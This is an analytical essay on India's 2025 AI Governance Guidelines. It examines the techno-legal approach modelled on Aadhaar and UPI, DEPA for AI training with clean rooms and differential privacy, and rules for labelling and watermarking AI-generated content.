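# The techno-legal approach and digital public infrastructure in India's AI governance guidelines

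## The guidelines, digital public infrastructure and the techno-legal idea

India has no statute specifically on artificial intelligence (AI). The government relies on existing laws, on the regulators of sectors such as banking and telecoms, and on the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released in November 2025. The guidelines favour a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of a technical system so that the system itself enforces or records compliance.

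The techno-legal idea is modelled on India's digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, checks that people are who they claim to be. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money instantly between bank accounts. DEPA, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, is a design for sharing data with permissions recorded in machine-readable form. Much of the debate over the guidelines is about whether a method that works for identity checks and payments would also work against the harms people fear from AI.

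### Two committees, two documents

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. That group formed a subcommittee on AI governance, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, dates the subcommittee to 9 November 2023, but USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) gives that date for the parent advisory group.

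MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report on 6 January 2025 and, according to the government's AI portal, IndiaAI, took comments until 27 February. Public bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY formed an eleven-person drafting committee to review the submissions and write the final text. The ministry released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm AZB & Partners in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025).

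Ravindran also chaired the second committee, and two other members of the subcommittee joined him: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT. iSPIRT is a technology policy group that promotes DEPA and says in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* that it first conceived the idea in 2016. The guidelines use DEPA as their worked example of the techno-legal approach, and their reference list includes an iSPIRT post defending it. A leading advocate of the design therefore helped both to draft the policy and to revise it. This doesn't discredit the design, but it is a reason to want evidence from people with less invested in it. The Centre for Internet & Society raised a similar concern about the draft's plan to bring industry experts into a new government secretariat, and asked for a cap on industry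 representatives and full disclosure of affiliations.

Rahul Matthan, a member of the drafting committee and a partner at the law firm Trilegal, had published his reservations about techno-legal regulation of AI in January 2025, six months before he joined the committee.

### An identity check and a payment

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, describes DPI as foundational digital systems that are accessible, secure and interoperable, and names Aadhaar and UPI first among its examples. The G20 group of large economies agreed on a longer definition, which the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in quotes in *DPI*. It adds that the systems are governed by "applicable legal frameworks and enabling rules" and respect human rights. The mention of rules matters for the techno-legal approach because software can only enforce a rule that someone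 has already made.

A woman opening a bank account with Aadhaar gives her Aadhaar number and either scans a fingerprint or types a one-time code sent to her registered phone. The bank's software encrypts this information and sends it through a licensed intermediary to the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar. The authority's server first checks that the request comes from an approved organisation and carries a valid digital signature. It then compares the fingerprint or code with the single record held under her number, rather than searching everyone's records for a match. The server returns a yes or a no, and for an account opening, a yes can include her name and address. If the answer is no, the bank cannot open the account this way.

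The system therefore enforces two rules by refusing to proceed. Nobody may query the database without approval, and nobody may pass the check on another person's number without that person's fingerprint or code. The system can only partly enforce a third rule, the legal requirement that the person consent. The request includes a field where the bank declares that it has obtained her consent. The server can reject a request that lacks this declaration, but it cannot find out whether anyone at the counter asked her.

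A UPI payment involves more parties but follows a simpler rule. A customer scans a shop's code, which holds the shop's payment address. Her app shows the payee's name, and she enters the amount and her PIN. The app encrypts the PIN and sends the request to the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the central switch. The switch routes the request to her bank, which checks the PIN and the balance. If both are in order, the bank debits her account, the switch instructs the shop's bank to credit the shop, and both sides get a confirmation. If the PIN is wrong, her bank declines the payment.

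The rule here is that no money leaves an account without the holder's authorisation. No inspector has to check afterwards whether the bank complied, because the payment could not have gone through otherwise, and each step leaves a record. But the bank has verified only that someone entered the right PIN, which a customer will also do if a fraudster has talked them into paying.

Both systems require every participant to pass through them. A bank that ignores the UPI protocol cannot make UPI payments, so the protocol binds it without further effort from a regulator.

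### From the draft to the final text

The drafting committee defined a techno-legal approach as one that "uses technology architectures to embed legal requirements directly into system design". Policymakers decide on a measure, engineers turn it into a technical standard or protocol, and systems built to that standard apply it automatically. The committee called this compliance by design and summed it up as "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

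The January draft had put the idea more ambitiously. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) recounts that the draft offered "digital by design" governance as a shift away from a "command-and-control" model, in which the state issues orders and punishes breaches. In *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), the law scholar Sriya Sridhar quotes the draft's statement that technology layers would supplement "legal and regulatory regimes". She also notes that the subcommittee thought technology might help identify which obligations and liabilities fall on whom in the chain of AI developers and deployers, a use that goes well beyond privacy or labelling. She expects this would require audit trails and traceable records.

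Sridhar found the term "techno-legal" unclear. It could mean regulation by design, where the law requires developers to build safeguards into their products. It could also mean only that regulators use better technology to do their existing work, which would give developers no new duties.

The final text gives techno-legal measures a more modest role, which is to "buttress existing policy choices, regulatory instruments, and voluntary measures". The committee said that a measure should have a clear regulatory objective, such as data protection or non-discrimination, and be likely to benefit a large number of people. It added that such measures tend to work best when they have been tested before. Its advice to regulators is narrower still. They should encourage these methods for goals such as privacy, cybersecurity and fairness where a policy on the matter already exists. The techno-legal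 passage does not include the idea of tracing liability through technology. Liability is covered separately, under a graded system in which responsibility depends on an actor's function, the level of risk and the care taken.

That omission concerns the point Matthan had doubted most. According to iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, a post written to answer him, he questioned whether technical records could establish chains of liability between the many firms behind an AI system. iSPIRT disagreed, and called techno-legal regulation "the only practicable and scalable way to regulate AI effectively". The committee, which included both Matthan and iSPIRT's co-founder, made the much more modest claim that such methods can support specific policy objectives.

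On Sridhar's question, the final definition leans towards regulation by design. But the guidelines only encourage companies to "explore the use of techno-legal solutions". A safeguard works automatically once a firm installs it, but the firm can choose not to. The comparison with UPI is weakest here, because a developer can train and release a model without connecting to any shared Indian system, and no central switch stands between the model and its users. Nothing prevents the release of a model without the safeguard unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires one.

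### Controls across the life cycle

In January 2026, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office followed the guidelines with a white paper on the techno-legal framework. The paper extends the discussion to controls across an AI system's life cycle and has no legal force. According to Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance*, the office describes the papers in this series as explanatory documents meant to inform policy deliberation. An earlier paper in the series, from December 2025, dealt with access to AI infrastructure.

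An AI system can comply with the law at one stage and break it at another, so it helps to sort the guidelines' examples by stage. Permission tokens and privacy-preserving computation act on data before and during training. Automated bias detection acts on the model. Watermarks, which are signals that let a detector recognise AI-generated content, act on the output. For systems in use, the committee wanted audit trails and a person who can override the output at critical decisions. Where a machine acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. A circuit breaker is perhaps the closest thing on the list to a UPI refusal, because the system stops when it reaches a number someone has set.

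An expert round table held before India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 took up the same theme. AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno-legal path for responsible AI governance* reports that participants wanted a standard way to evaluate responsible AI over the full life cycle, with safety measures built into the technology. They also discussed how regulators should respond to non-deterministic systems, which may give different answers to the same input, and acknowledged that techno-legal frameworks are hard to put into practice. These two difficulties are connected because testing a language model does not guarantee how it will respond to the next prompt, whereas a payment switch that has passed its tests will treat the next wrong PIN as it treated the last one.

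### How far the case holds

The argument for the approach rests on three benefits. First, it scales, because systems such as Aadhaar and UPI can extend a safeguard to enormous numbers of people, whereas inspectors could look at only a handful of firms. Second, it makes compliance less burdensome by replacing some paperwork with automated, standardised checks. Third, it builds in auditability, so a regulator can later see what happened.

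The argument from scale is sound for legal requirements that a machine can check at the moment it must act. A machine can check whether the account holder has authorised a payment, at least once a PIN counts as authorisation. But it cannot check whether a lending model discriminates until people have decided what counts as discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender with perfect foresight who lends to everyone who would repay, and no one else, approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the rule instead demands equal approval rates, say 50% each, the lender must turn down ten men who would repay and lend to ten women who would not. Software can enforce either rule, but people have to choose between them, decide whether the gap in repayment results from unequal pay that the law ought to correct, and revisit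 those judgements when circumstances change.

Non-discrimination is nonetheless one of the committee's two examples of a "clear regulatory objective". A protocol requires a clear test for whether a system has met its objective, and non-discrimination lacks one, even though the objective itself may well be clear.

The claim about cost is plausible, but the guidelines give no figures for it. A shared standard is likely to be cheap for a firm that already uses DPI and more expensive for one that must rebuild its systems to join. The guidelines do acknowledge that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce a model's performance on some benchmarks. Audit trails are useful evidence of which steps a system took and when. The consent field in an Aadhaar request is also a record, but only of the bank's declaration that the customer consented.

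Scale also multiplies mistakes, because a design that wrongly refuses people does so everywhere at once. The best-known Indian example is the people wrongly turned away by Aadhaar checks. The Centre for Internet & Society warned that "digital by design" governance could exclude many people, because internet access and literacy are lower in India than in the countries whose principles the draft borrowed. It cited a land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger. The programme had some success, but it also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The Centre advised mapping existing law and strengthening existing regulators before turning to techno-legal measures.

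The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, objected more generally that the draft's approach assumes tools such as watermarking, platform labels and fact-checking will sufficiently reduce the risks. It argued that bias, misuse and gaps in accountability are social and political problems that such tools may not solve. It also noted that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a person can challenge a discriminatory AI system under existing law. SFLC.in is sceptical of DPI itself, calling it a "pipe dream for digital inclusion & sovereignty" in the full title of its post.

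In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, published in Tech Policy Press, Amber Sinha (2025) argued that the government sees every emerging technology in terms of DPI, and that the final guidelines say little about accountability and liability. The Wire also complained that the guidelines create no enforceable duties, even where the state itself uses AI in welfare, policing and DPI. This is a serious gap in a policy modelled on state-backed systems, because citizens may need protection from the same body that designs the safeguards.

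The drafting committee anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote that DEPA's version for AI training has only a limited role in governing what a model does once trained, and that effective governance also needs bias audits, transparency about how systems reach decisions, and sector-specific rules for high-risk uses. It also asked for human oversight in sensitive sectors. This adequately answers the charge that technology cannot settle questions of fairness, because the committee accepts the charge. It is a weaker answer to Sinha and The Wire, because most of these additional measures are also recommendations and depend on the regulators whose capacity the Centre for Internet & Society doubted.

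Everything TMT's *India's Foray Into Algorithmic Governance*, a newsletter essay, discusses a reported MeitY plan that would go further by converting legal provisions directly into software code, so that data protection duties would enforce themselves with "minimal human intervention". The stated reason is that AI-driven cyberattacks move faster than officials do. The essay calls this logic seductive and constitutionally dangerous. The plan would also remove human review of the output, a safeguard the guidelines rely on.

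### The governing bodies and the question of an AI law

The drafting committee proposed an AI Governance Group to run all this. The group would be a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. It would bring together ministries, including MeitY, Home Affairs and External Affairs, and regulators such as the central bank and the competition and data protection authorities. A Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, and sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers. The January draft had suggested a similar structure, an inter-ministerial committee with a technical secretariat. In mid-February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed the Governance Group among the drafting committee's recommendations.

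Reports in April 2026 described an AI Governance and Economic Group. The name suggests that this is the proposed coordinating body, the AI Governance Group, with economic policy added to its remit. However, the name alone does not establish whether the new group has the chair, members and functions that the committee intended for the AI Governance Group, or whether the two are meant to coexist.

The committee held that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. Existing laws already cover many harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection act applies to training a model on personal data without consent. But the committee found gaps, and wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection because a model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It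 also wanted the Information Technology Act to make clear how its old category of "intermediary", which includes search engines and even cyber cafes, applies to systems that generate their own content. The committee's action plan includes new laws only as a long-term item.

Officials presented this restraint as deliberate. Ravindran told a reporter, in an article that LexisNexis reposted, that the committee avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". According to the same article, the final text gives more weight to innovation and less to minimising risk than the draft did. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast also argued that India does not yet need a sweeping law of the European kind, though he saw gaps in enforcement and deterrence under the data protection regime. Those gaps weaken his argument, because a policy of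 relying on existing law depends on that law being enforced.

The position began to shift in 2026. A parliamentary committee's report on AI, presented on 30 March, examined the regulatory framework, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. In July officials said that a law may be needed after all. The government promised a consultation paper in October, but it was delayed as of 6 December 2026.

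## How DEPA controls the use of data for AI training

DEPA was first used in finance, where it lets people send their records from one regulated institution to another. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, introduced the framework in 2016, and the Account Aggregator network opened in 2021. The drafting committee chose a later version, DEPA for AI Training, as its example of the techno-legal approach. The finance network moves a person's records once they consent, while the training version uses bulk data about many people and relies mainly on contracts between institutions.

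### One loan application

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of her bank statements. She could upload PDFs, but Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes a system in which the lender can request the statements through an account aggregator, a company that the Reserve Bank licenses to carry financial data between institutions. She opens the aggregator's app, links her bank account and sees what the lender is asking for.

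If she approves, the aggregator issues a consent record, a digitally signed file that software can read. It specifies who may have the data and for what purpose, which accounts and dates it covers, and when the permission expires. The aggregator passes the record to her bank. The bank's software checks the signature, compares the lender's request with the terms, and encrypts the statements so that the aggregator can deliver them but only the lender can read them.

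If the lender asks for two years of statements when she agreed to six months, the bank's software rejects the request. But once the lender has the statements, iSPIRT concedes that "today there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected". The lender could use them to sell her insurance, or keep them past the agreed date, without her or her bank seeing it. She has to rely on the lender's honesty and on financial regulators, as she would have with the PDFs.

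### Many consents, little evidence of understanding

The network has handled 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data shares, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). At the end of October, it connected 177 institutions that hold data with 1,212 that use it, through 16 aggregators. Sahamati, the network's self-regulatory body, estimates that the network supported 36.8 million loans worth ₹3.82 trillion in the financial year to March 2026, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). These loans made up 11.8% of retail and small-business loans by number and 8.4% by value.

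So lenders still made nearly nine in ten such loans without the network. Unlike UPI, it is easy to bypass, because a lender can still ask for PDFs. Sahamati also sees early signs of financial inclusion in the network's loans at participating institutions, 18.2% of which went to first-time borrowers and 19.8% to women. Those shares would be more informative if compared with the same figures for loans made without the network.

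None of these numbers measures whether people understood what they approved. The totals work out to about eleven data shares per consent, presumably because one approval can cover several accounts or repeated fetches. A borrower who taps "approve" once may not realise that the lender can fetch their data again next month. iSPIRT itself writes that people face repeated requests for permission, "often through long, opaque terms they don't fully understand". A survey asking borrowers a week later what they had agreed to would be better evidence than any count of approvals. The pricing model that took effect on 1 December 2026 charges for successful data fetches and pays data-holding institutions only if they meet minimum service levels. This rewards reliability but gives nobody a financial reason to make the consent screen clearer.

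### Why the training version relies less on consent

A loan decision uses one person's records once, for a purpose that person can understand. Training a model, by contrast, uses records from thousands or millions of people, and the developer may not know at the start everything the model will do. iSPIRT argues that asking each person for consent is impractical at this scale and can degrade the data.

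Its best evidence is a Canadian stroke registry that required individual consent from patients. Of the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not consent. A model trained only on the patients who consented would have learned from unusually mild cases. This is a good argument against relying on opt-in consent for medical data, but a weaker one for leaving patients out of the decision, since a registry can tell people about the research and let them opt out.

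iSPIRT's other point is that consent does not protect anyone from what a model later reveals. Language models can memorise passages of their training data, and attackers have extracted names and phone numbers from them. A person who agreed to the training is just as exposed as one who did not. DEPA for AI Training therefore tries to limit what can leak, whether or not the people in the data gave permission.

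### Two hospitals and one model

Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) lists the design's four parts as a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy. For example, a start-up might want to use brain scans held by two hospitals to train a model that outlines tumours.

The hospitals and the start-up find each other on the data exchange platform. Each hospital removes names and identity numbers from its scans and lists the dataset with a description. The start-up picks the two datasets and proposes terms.

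The three then sign an electronic contract that software can read and act on. It specifies the datasets, the permitted purpose, the privacy settings, who receives the finished model and who pays whom. The hospitals approve these terms, whereas in the Account Aggregator network approval comes from the borrower, whose role corresponds to the patient's.

Next, the hospitals encrypt their scans and upload them to the secure data environment, which iSPIRT calls a confidential clean room. It runs inside an isolated part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the cloud company operating the machine should be unable to read it. Before any scan is decrypted, the processor produces an attestation, a signed proof of which code it is running. The clean room receives the decryption keys, and training begins, only if that code matches what the contract allows. If someone has added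 a line that copies the scans elsewhere, the code no longer matches and the keys are withheld.

Inside the clean room, the software combines the two datasets and trains the model with differential privacy. Only the trained model and the logs come out, and only the start-up can decrypt the model. An auditor can later check the logs to see which data went into the model and under which contract.

According to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said at the launch of the official handbook that under DEPA "the model travels to the data". This is slightly imprecise, because in iSPIRT's walk-through, which follows three imaginary drug companies, the data also travel to the clean room, in encrypted form. A hospital that joins therefore relies on the encryption and the chip to protect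 its data, instead of its own locked server room.

### The privacy budget

A clean room keeps the scans in, but the model comes out, and a model can carry traces of its training data. Differential privacy limits those traces. During training, the software caps how much any single record can change the model and adds random noise to each update. The formal guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

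Here $M$ is the computation, in this case the whole training run, including its noise. $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. $S$ is any set of possible results, such as all the models that have unusually high confidence about one particular scan. $\Pr$ is the probability, over the random noise, that the result falls in that set, and $e$ is about 2.718. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change this probability, so a smaller value means more privacy. $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which designers keep close to zero. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every set of results.

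If $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and a result has a 1% probability without a certain patient's scan, adding her scan can raise that probability to at most 2.7%. Anyone who sees the result can therefore learn only a limited amount about whether her scan was in the data.

Suppose the hospitals allow five training runs on the same scans, each with $\varepsilon = 1$. Under basic composition, the simplest way of adding up the loss, the total is $\varepsilon = 5$, and $e^5$ is about 148. Multiplying 1% by 148 gives more than 100%, which sets no limit. Applying the inequality to the opposite result gives a ceiling of about 99.3%, so the guarantee for that result is still almost meaningless. The real leak may be far smaller, and more refined accounting often gives tighter totals.

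This is why the design includes a privacy budget. Each training run uses some of it, and when it runs out the software should refuse further training on that dataset. The budget works only if somebody counts every use. A hospital that signs separate contracts with five developers has to add up the privacy loss under all five, and two hospitals that treated the same patient may each add to her privacy loss without knowing about the other. The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the software protects each scan separately at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a patient has four scans, her overall guarantee is only $\varepsilon = 4$.

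India's data protection rules set no value for $\varepsilon$, so whoever writes the contract or sets the technical standard decides how much privacy patients should have. Few hospital administrators will know whether an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or 10 is reasonable.

### The handbook and the pilots

MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, unveiled the *DEPA for AI Training Handbook* at a roundtable in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, and the ministry announced the launch the next day. The ministry prepared the handbook with iSPIRT, whose co-founder sat on both committees behind the guidelines. According to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), the official release described a framework that lets institutions collaborate on training data and trace where the data came from and how developers used it. The handbook, which iSPIRT calls a draft for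 discussion, creates no legal duty to use the system.

According to Business Standard, the handbook estimates that the framework could help AI add $500 billion to India's economy by 2030, though no pilots have been completed. The figure includes whatever AI might add to the economy if data became easier to share, so it is not a measured benefit of DEPA. Abrar (2026), in *India's DEPA Framework*, reports plans for pilots in finance and healthcare, cross-border agreements, and incentives for data providers.

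Nobody appears to have published results from a DEPA training deployment. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* presents demonstrations on brain-tumour scans, credit defaults and COVID-19 data, but gives no figures for accuracy or privacy. iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the project's code page, describes the software as unfinished and warns against using it in production. Even the academic chapter proposing the design, by Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, was written partly by iSPIRT volunteers.

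The closest thing to a field result comes from a different product, DEPA Private Inferencing, which runs an existing model or query inside a clean room. A commercial bank and a financial technology firm used it to check whether the firm's customers already had accounts at the bank. iSPIRT reports more than 2 million checks in two weeks, with 99% taking less than a tenth of a second. This is decent evidence that clean rooms can run at commercial speed. But a yes-or-no lookup involves no training, so it avoids the noise and lost accuracy that come with private training.

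Critics of the handbook have also asked what is new about it, given that Finland and Britain's National Health Service already run secure environments for health data. iSPIRT answers that the common protocol is new. It points to a brain-tumour project in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements, and expects standard contracts to cut that time. Such contracts may well shorten the drafting. The health pilot could test whether they also overcome hospitals' reluctance to share data, if it reports how many hospitals declined and why.

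### What privacy costs in accuracy

Recent evidence supports the drafting committee's warning about lost performance. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation of the training text, but the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also covers only individual passages of text, not everything a given person wrote.

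Hospitals' models would lose less performance if they were first trained on public data and private scans were used only to adapt them. In *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025), Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that models for well-structured imaging tasks could keep their performance. In other cases, strict privacy settings often caused severe losses, especially on complex or under-represented data, and the losses varied between demographic groups.

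The unevenness arises because a method that limits the influence of each record has the most trouble learning patterns that appear in only a few records. iSPIRT objects to opt-in consent because it leaves vulnerable patients out of the data, but a model trained with strong differential privacy can work badly for these patients even when their data is included. The pilots should therefore report accuracy by group, along with the $\varepsilon$ they used and the accuracy of the same model without noise.

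iSPIRT accepts that noise can cost accuracy and says that some uses may call for other privacy controls. That flexibility is sensible, but it means that "trained under DEPA" will not by itself tell a patient how strong the protection was.

### How far to trust the hardware

The clean room's security guarantees depend on the processor. In October 2025, academic researchers published attacks, including TEE.fail, that used inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, with the right keys, could also forge an attestation, making a tampered machine appear to run approved code. Chipmakers generally exclude attacks of this kind from the protection they promise.

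A clean room is still much harder for most remote attackers to breach than an ordinary server. But iSPIRT's claim also covers the cloud operator, which has physical access to the machines. Security therefore still depends partly on locks, cameras and staff vetting at the data centre, and a hospital should ask about these before it uploads anything. The arrangement also fits poorly with iSPIRT's talk of data sovereignty, since the demonstration needs a subscription to Microsoft's Azure cloud and the chips come from foreign designers.

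### After the model leaves

The drafting committee conceded that DEPA for AI Training does little to control a model after training. In the hospital example, the contract allows the start-up to train a model for outlining tumours. After decrypting the model, the start-up could sell it to an insurer that wants to predict which patients will be expensive. The contract would forbid this and the logs would help prove where the model came from, but no software would block the sale. Similarly, no software would stop the lender from misusing the shopkeeper's bank statements once it held them.

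Differential privacy doesn't help here, because it only protects people from being singled out by their presence in the data. If the model correctly learns that a certain kind of scan predicts high medical bills, an insurer can use that against every patient with such a scan, including those who were never in either hospital. Private Inferencing, which keeps the model inside a clean room and returns only approved kinds of answer, would give the hospitals more control. But it would make the model less useful to the start-up, which may want to adapt it or run it on a hospital's own machines.

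iSPIRT expects companies called data collaboratives to organise these projects, most of them for profit. They would recruit the hospitals, collect the developers' payments, share out the proceeds and answer for compliance with the contract. A collaborative would thus earn money when training goes ahead and bear responsibility for stopping it when it shouldn't. Outside audits would matter a good deal.

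### The data protection act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, governs digital personal data across the economy. The government issued the Act's rules about a week after the guidelines came out in early November 2025. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and those on registering consent managers in mid-November 2026. The main provisions, including those on notice, consent, security safeguards and individual rights, take effect in May 2027. Until then, an older, narrower provision on sensitive data in the Information Technology Act continues to apply.

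A consent manager is a company, registered with the Board, through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. It resembles an account aggregator for the whole economy, and the rules bar it from reading the data it passes along. It could record a patient's consent to the use of her scans for training and pass on her withdrawal, but it could not remove their influence from a model already trained on them. iSPIRT acknowledges that reliably removing one record's influence generally means retraining from scratch, and under the Act, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

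Developers need a legal basis for using personal data. Mondaq's *From Principles to Practice*, which covers a separate handbook for AI developers, lists two: consent and legitimate use. The Act's legitimate uses include medical emergencies and state benefits, but there is no general permission for AI training. The Act does exempt research that meets set standards and makes no decisions about particular individuals, and it doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves. MeitY's guidelines listed several unresolved questions, including how far both exceptions extend, what role consent managers have in AI, and whether limiting data to a stated purpose is compatible with how AI systems work.

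Whether hospitals need consent to share de-identified scans through DEPA depends largely on whether the scans still count as personal data. The Act covers data about anyone who is identifiable from it. iSPIRT says that clean rooms remove "the need for consent specifically for data sharing", although it adds that consent should remain where the law requires it. But the handbook also argues that simple anonymisation fails because people can be re-identified. If so, some of the data going into the clean room may still legally be personal data, and the hospitals would need consent or an exemption however good the encryption is. A ruling from the Board would do more to settle this question than additional software.

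The committee had relied on this Act to deal with training on personal data without consent. Under the notified timetable, that protection does not begin until May 2027. If the finance and health pilots start sooner, the participating institutions will write their privacy terms before the Act's main duties apply to them.

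## Labelling and tracing AI-generated content

DEPA's controls end when a trained model leaves the clean room. Labelling and tracing apply to what the model produces afterwards. The government has moved from advice to binding rules in this area. Since 20 February 2026, Indian law has required online services to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video.

Content authentication means finding out whether an AI system made or altered a piece of content, and traceability means finding out which system or person it came from. A news editor checking a clip of a minister mainly needs authentication, while police looking for the maker of a fake nude need traceability. A mark that reads "made by AI" authenticates a picture without identifying anyone. A serial number linked to a user's account does both, but removes the user's anonymity.

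### What the two committees proposed

In its January 2025 draft, the subcommittee leaned towards tracing AI-generated content. It considered existing law sufficient to prosecute malicious deepfakes but saw a gap in detecting and removing them before they did serious harm. According to Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, it suggested assigning unique, immutable identifiers to the different participants and watermarking content throughout its life cycle. The identifiers were modelled on the consent artefact, the signed permission record that also underlies DEPA, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*. An investigator could then trace a harmful clip from the account that shared it to the tool that made it. The subcommittee also looked to platform labels and fact-checking tools, according to the Internet Governance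 Project.

The analogy with consent records is poor, because a bank has to know whose statements it is releasing, but nobody needs to know who made a satirical clip unless it breaks the law. The subcommittee partly recognised this danger and wanted periodic reviews to check that automated tools respected free speech and privacy.

The drafting committee was more cautious about tracing. It accepted that attribution tools could be useful, but noted that malicious actors can bypass them and that the tools put citizens' privacy at risk. MeitY's guidelines recommend a committee of experts from government, industry, academia and standards bodies to develop global authentication standards and test them rigorously. They also ask the proposed AI Governance Group to review Indian law on the subject and recommend technical or legal measures against deepfakes.

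Under the recommendations, the expert committee was to focus on "certifying information as genuine", which is different from labelling fakes. For example, a camera that digitally signs its photographs helps a photographer prove that a picture is real, even if forgers do not label their fakes.

MeitY issued labelling rules without waiting for either body. It published the draft on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the guidelines, and the final rules in February 2026, when the Governance Group had been recommended but not yet set up. The hurry is understandable, because the drafting committee had itself called for immediate action on deepfakes. But it meant that the ministry wrote binding technical duties before anyone had done the testing that the committee wanted.

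### Signed provenance records

The guidelines cite the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Under this standard, an AI image generator records information about each picture it produces, such as which tool made it and when. It then computes a hash, a short string derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another picture with the same hash.

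The company behind the generator signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this signature with the matching public key, which is in a certificate that identifies the company. The software packs the statements, hash, signature and certificate into a record called a manifest and attaches it to the image file.

When a newsroom receives the picture, its software recomputes the hash from the image and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. If someone has altered the picture since the signing, the hashes differ and the check fails. But if an editor cropped it in software that supports the standard, that software will have added a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so the newsroom can see both steps.

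A valid manifest proves who signed the statements and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true.

The scheme's practical weakness is that the manifest is attached to the file as metadata, which many platforms discard when they process an upload. The product chief of Digimarc, a watermarking company, told Engadget's *Can digital watermarking protect us from generative AI?* that metadata often doesn't survive ordinary sharing. Someone who sees the flooded street on a social network then has no manifest to check, and can't distinguish the picture from one that never had a manifest, which could be a real photograph or a fake from a tool that signs nothing. Engadget describes combining the manifest with a watermark in the image itself. The watermark can point to a stored copy of the manifest, so that later viewers can recover it.

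### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is embedded in the content itself, so it does not depend on an attached file. The "green list" method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example for text.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding token and a key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. It then gives the green tokens a small advantage. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. It computes

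$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and $G$ is the number of green tokens found. Text without the watermark should contain about $\gamma T$ green tokens, and $z$ measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations.

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a text of 200 tokens, treating each as one word, would contain about 100 green words by chance. If the detector finds 130, $z$ is about 4.2, which exceeds a threshold of 4. If someone has reworded the text and only 110 green words remain, $z$ falls to about 1.4 and the detector misses it.

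Lowering the threshold would catch the reworded text, but it would also wrongly flag many more texts written by people. Out of 100 million such texts, a threshold of $z = 4$ would wrongly flag about 3,000, while $z = 1.4$ would wrongly flag about 8 million. Short texts are also hard to detect, because a 20-word caption needs at least 19 green words to reach $z = 4$.

Image and audio watermarks work differently in detail, but their detectors also involve a trade-off between missed marks and false alarms. A platform may need a separate detector for each company's watermark, whereas any software that supports C2PA can read any C2PA manifest.

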